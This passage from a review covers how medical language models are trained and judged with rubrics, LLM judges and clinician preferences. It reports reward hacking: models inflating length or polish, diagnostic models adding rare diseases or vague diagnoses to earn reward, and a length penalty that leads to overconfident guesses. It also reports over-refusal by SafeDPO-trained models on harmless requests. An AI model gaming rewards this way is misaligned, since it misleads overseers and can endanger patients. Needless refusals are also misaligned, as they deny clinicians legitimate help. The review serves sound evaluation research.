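Lyu and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to teach clinical standards. When they fine-tuned a model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to fit HealthBench rubrics, it improved on the training questions but not reliably on new ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, SFT on answers released with the training rubrics raised the HealthBench score by 9.1 points, compared with 5.8 for reinforcement learning. SFT also improved the model's performance on the criteria physicians had agreed on. But its score on medical exam questions dropped by 5.7 points, about twice the loss from reinforcement learning.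 A hospital with good rubrics should therefore also try SFT on answers that satisfy them.

### Can an LLM judge replace a clinician?

The problem is worse when the judge is a weak model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Early in training, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the trained model's newly earned points. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

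Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly does not assess what the rubric leaves out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Comparisons with clinicians give mixed results. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B as a judge on the 576 MOOVE pairs where clinicians had agreed on the better answer. Its kappa with the clinicians was between 0.57 and 0.61 on criteria such as clinical soundness and completeness, but only 0.31 on safety. Clinicians agreed with each other no more closely on safety, so the judge did about as well as another clinician would have. This low agreement is a reason to doubt safety labels from a single rater, whether clinician or model. The judge may do worse on pairs where clinicians disagreed about the better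 answer, which this test excluded.

The most detailed test, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, July 2026), compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians on 524 questions from community health workers. Both AI models and local clinicians had answered the questions. The judges and the six clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and the clinicians discussed any large differences. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was reliably within 0.2 points of theirs.

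| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | General tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to clinicians overall |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| Best weighted combination | 5 | Mixed |

A judge can give the same average score as clinicians while disagreeing with them about which answers are good, so even a match is a modest achievement. Across all criteria, judges agreed with clinicians less (average kappa 0.22) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.32) or judges agreed with each other (0.53).

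All five judges gave nearly every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some. Most also favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did, and were more lenient about irrelevant content than about missing content. Three of the five judges gave scores that were clearly further from the clinicians' when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

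These faults would affect training differently. Because GRPO uses relative scores, a judge that is equally harsh to every answer does little damage, but one that gives every answer full marks on bias gives the model no training signal about bias. A preference for length is worse because it pushes the model toward longer answers at every step.

Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt and did not train the AI judges, so better prompts or training might narrow the gap. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard. Most had three years' experience, and they favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family.

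The form of the rubric probably explains part of the contrast with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 judged answers about as well as doctors did. In HealthBench, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about one case, such as whether the answer gives a particular dose. On the Rwandan scale, the judge rates something as broad as understanding of the local context, which requires knowledge that the rubric doesn't supply. Specific criteria make judging easier because whoever writes them does more of the clinical thinking.

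*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, none of which tested whether LLM judges treat demographic groups fairly. Of these studies, 36 used GPT models as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge can share blind spots with models from its own family and so score them too highly. Developers should at least use a judge from one model family for training and a judge from another for the final test.

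### Criteria nobody thought to write down

The arguments for rubrics are low cost and openness. In Rwanda, the most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. A hospital can also read a rubric before training and see what it will reward. If a guideline changes, staff can edit the affected criteria and rescore the answers. When two clinicians disagree, a rubric helps them find what they disagree about.

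A rubric doesn't settle the disagreement, though. For the 84-year-old man with pneumonia who wants to stay at home, someone still has to decide whether recommending hospital earns points, loses points or is scored according to his wishes. Once that decision is in the rubric, the judge applies it to every similar patient.

Clinicians who compare answers directly can reject one for a fault that no written criterion covers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it. A clinician comparing that answer with one that left out the test could have rejected it.

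Developers can use such objections to improve their rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. A hospital could do this on a small scale by having clinicians compare a few dozen answers at intervals during training, without showing them the rubric. If the clinicians start to prefer the older model's answers while the reward is still rising, the team should stop the run and ask them why.

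## Are the answers clinicians prefer also the safer ones?

Clinicians usually prefer the safer answer when they see a difference in safety, but in about 40% of comparisons they score both answers as equally safe. They then choose based on other qualities, such as detail and clarity. The preferred answer can also be dangerous, because it only has to be better than one alternative. A model trained on these choices could therefore learn to write longer or more polished answers without becoming safer.

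### How often choices and safety scores disagree

On MOOVE, each clinician chooses between two answers and scores both from −2 to +2. In August 2026, Elhassan and colleagues used these choices and scores to test whether preference is a good guide to safety. They counted a score of −1 or lower as a failure and focused on harmlessness (whether the advice could hurt a patient) and accuracy (whether it is correct and follows current guidelines).

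They had complete data for 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. For each criterion, they report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one (the contradiction rate) and how often it scored no higher (the non-informativeness rate). The second rate counts both lower scores and ties, so subtracting the first gives the share of ties.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction) | Chosen answer scored no higher (non-informativeness) |
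|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 41.5% |

When a clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, the chosen answer was the safer one 93% of the time, which is closer agreement than the title *Preferred, Not Safer* suggests. Ties are the larger problem, since in 19.8% of comparisons the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the criteria.

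Tied answers can both be safe or both be dangerous. If a clinician scores both at −1 and picks the clearer one, DPO raises the probability of that dangerous answer relative to the other.

The agreement is also probably too high, because the same clinician chose the preferred answer and scored the answers. Liking an answer can raise all of its scores, and a hazard the clinician overlooks will affect neither the choice nor the scores. Having a second clinician score the answers without knowing which one the first had preferred would be a better test.

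### Popular models with high failure rates

Elhassan and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each of 12 models, using clinicians' choices between the models' answers. The table lists eight of the models, from most to least preferred.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
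| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred and had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed less than half as often, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS-120B over Gemini only 52% of the time. A hospital that chose between them by preference alone would accept a much higher failure rate for almost no gain in preference.

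The Meditron version of Llama 3.3 is predicted to beat its base model in 57% of comparisons, but it had more than twice the base model's rate of harmlessness failures. Both had a 0.0% rate of accuracy failures, though those rates are probably based on few ratings, since the confidence intervals around the models' accuracy scores are wide. This comparison is between two finished models, so it doesn't show that training on preferences made either less safe.

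These examples show that a high preference score doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, but not that preferred models are generally more dangerous. One figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the 12 rows of its main table give about −0.06, which is practically none. With so few models, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.5.

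The models also answered different questions. Specialties chose models relevant to their work, and five models that can read images also received electrocardiograms (ECGs), and their failure rates on these were 35% to 53%. Those cases may explain much of GPT-4o's poor accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B received no images, but a harder mix of written cases could explain its failures.

Failure rates varied even more by specialty. Elhassan and colleagues called an answer dangerous if it failed on either harmlessness or accuracy. They found that 89.9% of answers about ECGs were dangerous, compared with 38.2% in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. General surgery had no dangerous answers, but with only 41 answers the true rate could be as high as 7%. The questions also differed in length, averaging 16 words in endocrinology and 98 in intensive care. The ECG figure is far above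 the rates for individual models on ECGs, so the two analyses must count failures differently. Still, the specialties differ enough that a hospital should ask for failure rates in the departments that will use the model, not just an average.

### What else influences the choice

To find out what clinicians were responding to, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict their choices from three groups of features. They measured each prediction with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

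pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features / log-likelihood without them)

A value of 0 means that the features don't help at all, and 1 means that they predict every choice with certainty.

| Differences between the two answers | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer or escalating care | 0.0002 |
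| All of these | 0.731 |

The paper converts the first three values into shares, giving 51.6% to "surface" features and 48.3% to safety. But the two groups overlap heavily, because their separate values add up to far more than 0.731. Each group still explains something the other doesn't, since adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the value by about 0.14, and doing the reverse raises it by about 0.18.

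"Surface" is also a misleading label for completeness. An answer that leaves out a warning is incomplete and may be unsafe, so some of the effect of surface features is sound clinical judgement. Expertise did not remove the effect. Surface features had the larger share in comparisons by surgeons (57.8%) and in internal medicine (54.1%), and their share was highest in urology (66.4%).

Length is harder to interpret. Preferred answers tended to be longer on both MOOVE and MedArena, but on MedArena, Wu and colleagues found no clear effect of length after accounting for formatting. About a third of the MedArena users who gave a reason for their choice cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. Clinicians may like long answers because those answers contain more useful information.

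On MOOVE, however, long answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time and short ones 22.6%. Even the lower figure is above the failure rate of every model in the main table, which is a reason to be cautious about both percentages. Difficult cases may also produce both longer answers and more failures. The most cautious conclusion is that an answer's length is not evidence that it is safe.

Replacing clinicians with AI judges doesn't remove the preference for length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a clinical question was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model Apertus-8B beat its base model in 75.3% of an AI judge's comparisons, but in only 59.5% when the answers were similar in length.

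### Why training could make the problem worse

Elhassan and colleagues studied how clinicians evaluate answers, but did not test how training on those choices affects a model. Training could plausibly turn clinicians' mild preference for longer answers into a consistent behaviour, because DPO at a low β makes a model almost always give the kind of answer that a modest majority prefers.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers even longer or more confident than any the clinicians saw, because the model keeps generating new answers during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models most often exploit their reward through writing style, especially length. It also reports similar shortcuts in models trained with DPO.

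*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, the June 2026 study of medical models that read images, describes one such shortcut. Experts' choices are expensive to collect, so developers often use the reference report as the preferred answer. These references are usually shorter and more structured than the model's own reports. With DPO, the model learned to copy their length, which improved its ranking of the preference pairs but not its clinical accuracy.

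Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, found the same pattern in chest X-ray reports. They compared raw reference reports with versions that kept the facts but used the model's style. Using the raw reports as preferred answers slightly increased word overlap with the references but reduced clinical accuracy.

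SFT has no built-in measure of safety either, since its loss does not distinguish a tenfold overdose from a synonym, so unsafe preferences alone are not enough reason to return to it. SFT does pull a model towards the length and tone of its reference answers, whereas preference training can push it well past anything in the data. Faulty references are also easier to find, because a reader can spot the error in a single answer, while a bias towards polish may appear only across thousands of pairs that each look reasonable.

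### Feedback on the phrases that matter

The June study's remedy, called FIRE-MPO, is to make the two answers in a pair differ only in their medical content. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image.
2. If the answer is wrong, another AI model replaces only the incorrect medical words, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer. If it is right, the AI model inserts a plausible error to make the rejected answer.
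3. The loss compares only the words that differ, such as "left" and "right".
4. A second comparison uses a copy of the image with noise over the relevant area and reverses the preference. This discourages the model from giving the right answer when it can't see the evidence.
5. A penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the starting model.

The last step is essential because the loss now depends on very few words. Without the penalty, the score for chest X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

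The researchers also checked which words training had rewarded. They used three trained models to score the same X-ray reports, then recorded which model gave the medical words the largest reward. By chance, each model would rank first on a third of the reports. The DPO model ranked first on 14%, a model trained with pairs weighted by clinical importance on 27%, and the FIRE-MPO model on 59%.

Clinical performance also improved. The table gives average scores on two sets of questions about medical images and one set of chest X-ray reports.

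| Model | Before preference training | DPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 61.2 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.2 | 62.7 | 67.4 |

Both FIRE-MPO's pairs and its new loss improved scores on one set of image questions. With pairs written in the style of the references, DPO scored 62.0 and the new loss scored 63.8. With FIRE-MPO's pairs, DPO scored 64.3 and the new loss scored 68.1. But rewarding only parts of an answer doesn't always help. Mask-DPO, another method that does this, did worse than ordinary DPO on HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B.

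AI models made the edits and GPT-4o-mini graded the image questions, so the study doesn't show that clinicians would find the answers safer. Automatic edits can also make a model worse. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-4o rewrite reports without first listing which findings were wrong, the trained model did worse than the SFT model it started from.

An ordinary preference pair doesn't record why a clinician chose one answer over the other. A hospital could capture part of the reason by having clinicians mark the words that decided their choice. This works for errors such as a wrong dose or the wrong side of the body, but less well for a missing warning, because there is no phrase to mark. Adding the warning to one answer would solve that problem, but it would also make the preferred answer longer.

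### Safety scores, flipped labels and minimum conditions

A more direct remedy is to keep safety scores separate from preferences. Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting failure rates next to any preference ranking, and a developer could also train a separate reward model on the safety scores. Clinicians could then prefer an answer for its clarity without that preference counting towards its safety score. But clinicians often disagree about which answer is safer, so a single clinician's score is a weak basis for training the safety reward model.

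Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct clinicians' preferences using their scores. When a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the team reversed the preference, then recalculated the ranking. Several of the more cautious models moved up. However, these contradictions affect at most about 6% of comparisons with complete data, and reversing them does not address the ties. The team also did not train a model on the corrected labels.

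Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, did test label flipping in training, using general conversations that included dangerous requests. People had marked each answer as safe or unsafe, separately from how helpful it was. SafeDPO applies three rules:

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

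It can also require a larger gap between the scores of a safe answer and an unsafe one. The table shows results on a separate test of 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

| Training | Safe responses to unsafe requests | Full or partial refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the more helpful answer | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, after removing pairs with an unsafe preferred answer | 26.5% | 0.4% |
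| DPO on the safer answer | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing bad pairs was not enough, because training also required pairs in which the unsafe answer lost. In a separate comparison, five people gave SafeDPO's answers an average safety score of 0.943, against 0.43 for the SFT model it started from. SafeDPO scored lower on helpfulness, at 0.499 against 0.868, partly because many of the questions were requests for help that a safe model should refuse.

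The refusals are a serious obstacle in medicine. Refusing is the safe response to a request for weapon-making instructions, but it may harm a patient when a nurse asks about a morphine dose. A medical version would have to label harmful omissions and needless refusals as unsafe too. It also should not discard every pair with two unsafe answers, since the model most needs help with those cases. Clinicians could write a correct answer instead.

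SafeDPO's rules come from a minimum safety condition, which requires maximizing reward among safe answers only. Many other methods use a softer condition. The overview in *BSO* (2026) includes one that subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the reward. Others limit the average harm across all answers. A strict condition fits medicine better because average harm can stay within its limit even if one answer in a thousand is lethal.

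In theory, SafeDPO produces a model that never gives an unsafe answer, but only if the safety labels are right and training reaches the ideal solution. On the project's main test, an automatic checker still classed about 3% of the trained model's answers as unsafe. ProMedical's safety veto has the same weakness.

### Controlling length

A team can subtract points for length, but the model may then exploit something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter general model with GRPO and this reward:

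adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They raised the penalty weight λ from 0 to 8, which shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as they intended. The model's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an exam-style test would not have detected the drop. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused both shifts.

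One likely explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words. A model pushed to be brief can drop "this may be" and state a guess as fact. In a medical answer, it could also leave out a warning or a question about kidney function.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, so the team has to examine what the newly trained model writes. For a hospital, that means tracking confidence, omissions, accuracy and length. Comparing answers of similar length during data collection is gentler because it weakens the link between length and being preferred without rewarding brevity.

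### Checking against outcomes

The remaining option is to reward answers that prove correct instead of answers clinicians like. A confirmed diagnosis doesn't depend on how well the answer reads. The two standards can give different results, as in the infertility study, where specialists preferred answers from the model with the slightly lower automatic score.

Models can exploit these checks too. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case, which raised the chance of a match, or gave diagnoses so vague that they fitted many diseases. To counter this, training included a penalty for diagnoses that contradicted the facts of the case. Answers also earned no reward if they were so vague that they matched most of the diagnoses doctors had considered and ruled out.

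Patient outcomes are harder to use as a check. A patient may recover despite bad advice or die despite good advice, and the outcome may not be known for months. Rare harms are also hard to detect. If a certain kind of advice seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a team would need to follow about 3,000 patients who received it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Deliberate tests can find such harms sooner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) recommends checking models trained on clinical preferences for premature diagnoses, unjustified escalation, unnecessary questions or tests, and poor performance on uncommon cases with serious consequences. A hospital could write several hundred of these uncommon, serious cases, keep them out of training, and have clinicians who did not supply the preferences score the model's answers for harm.
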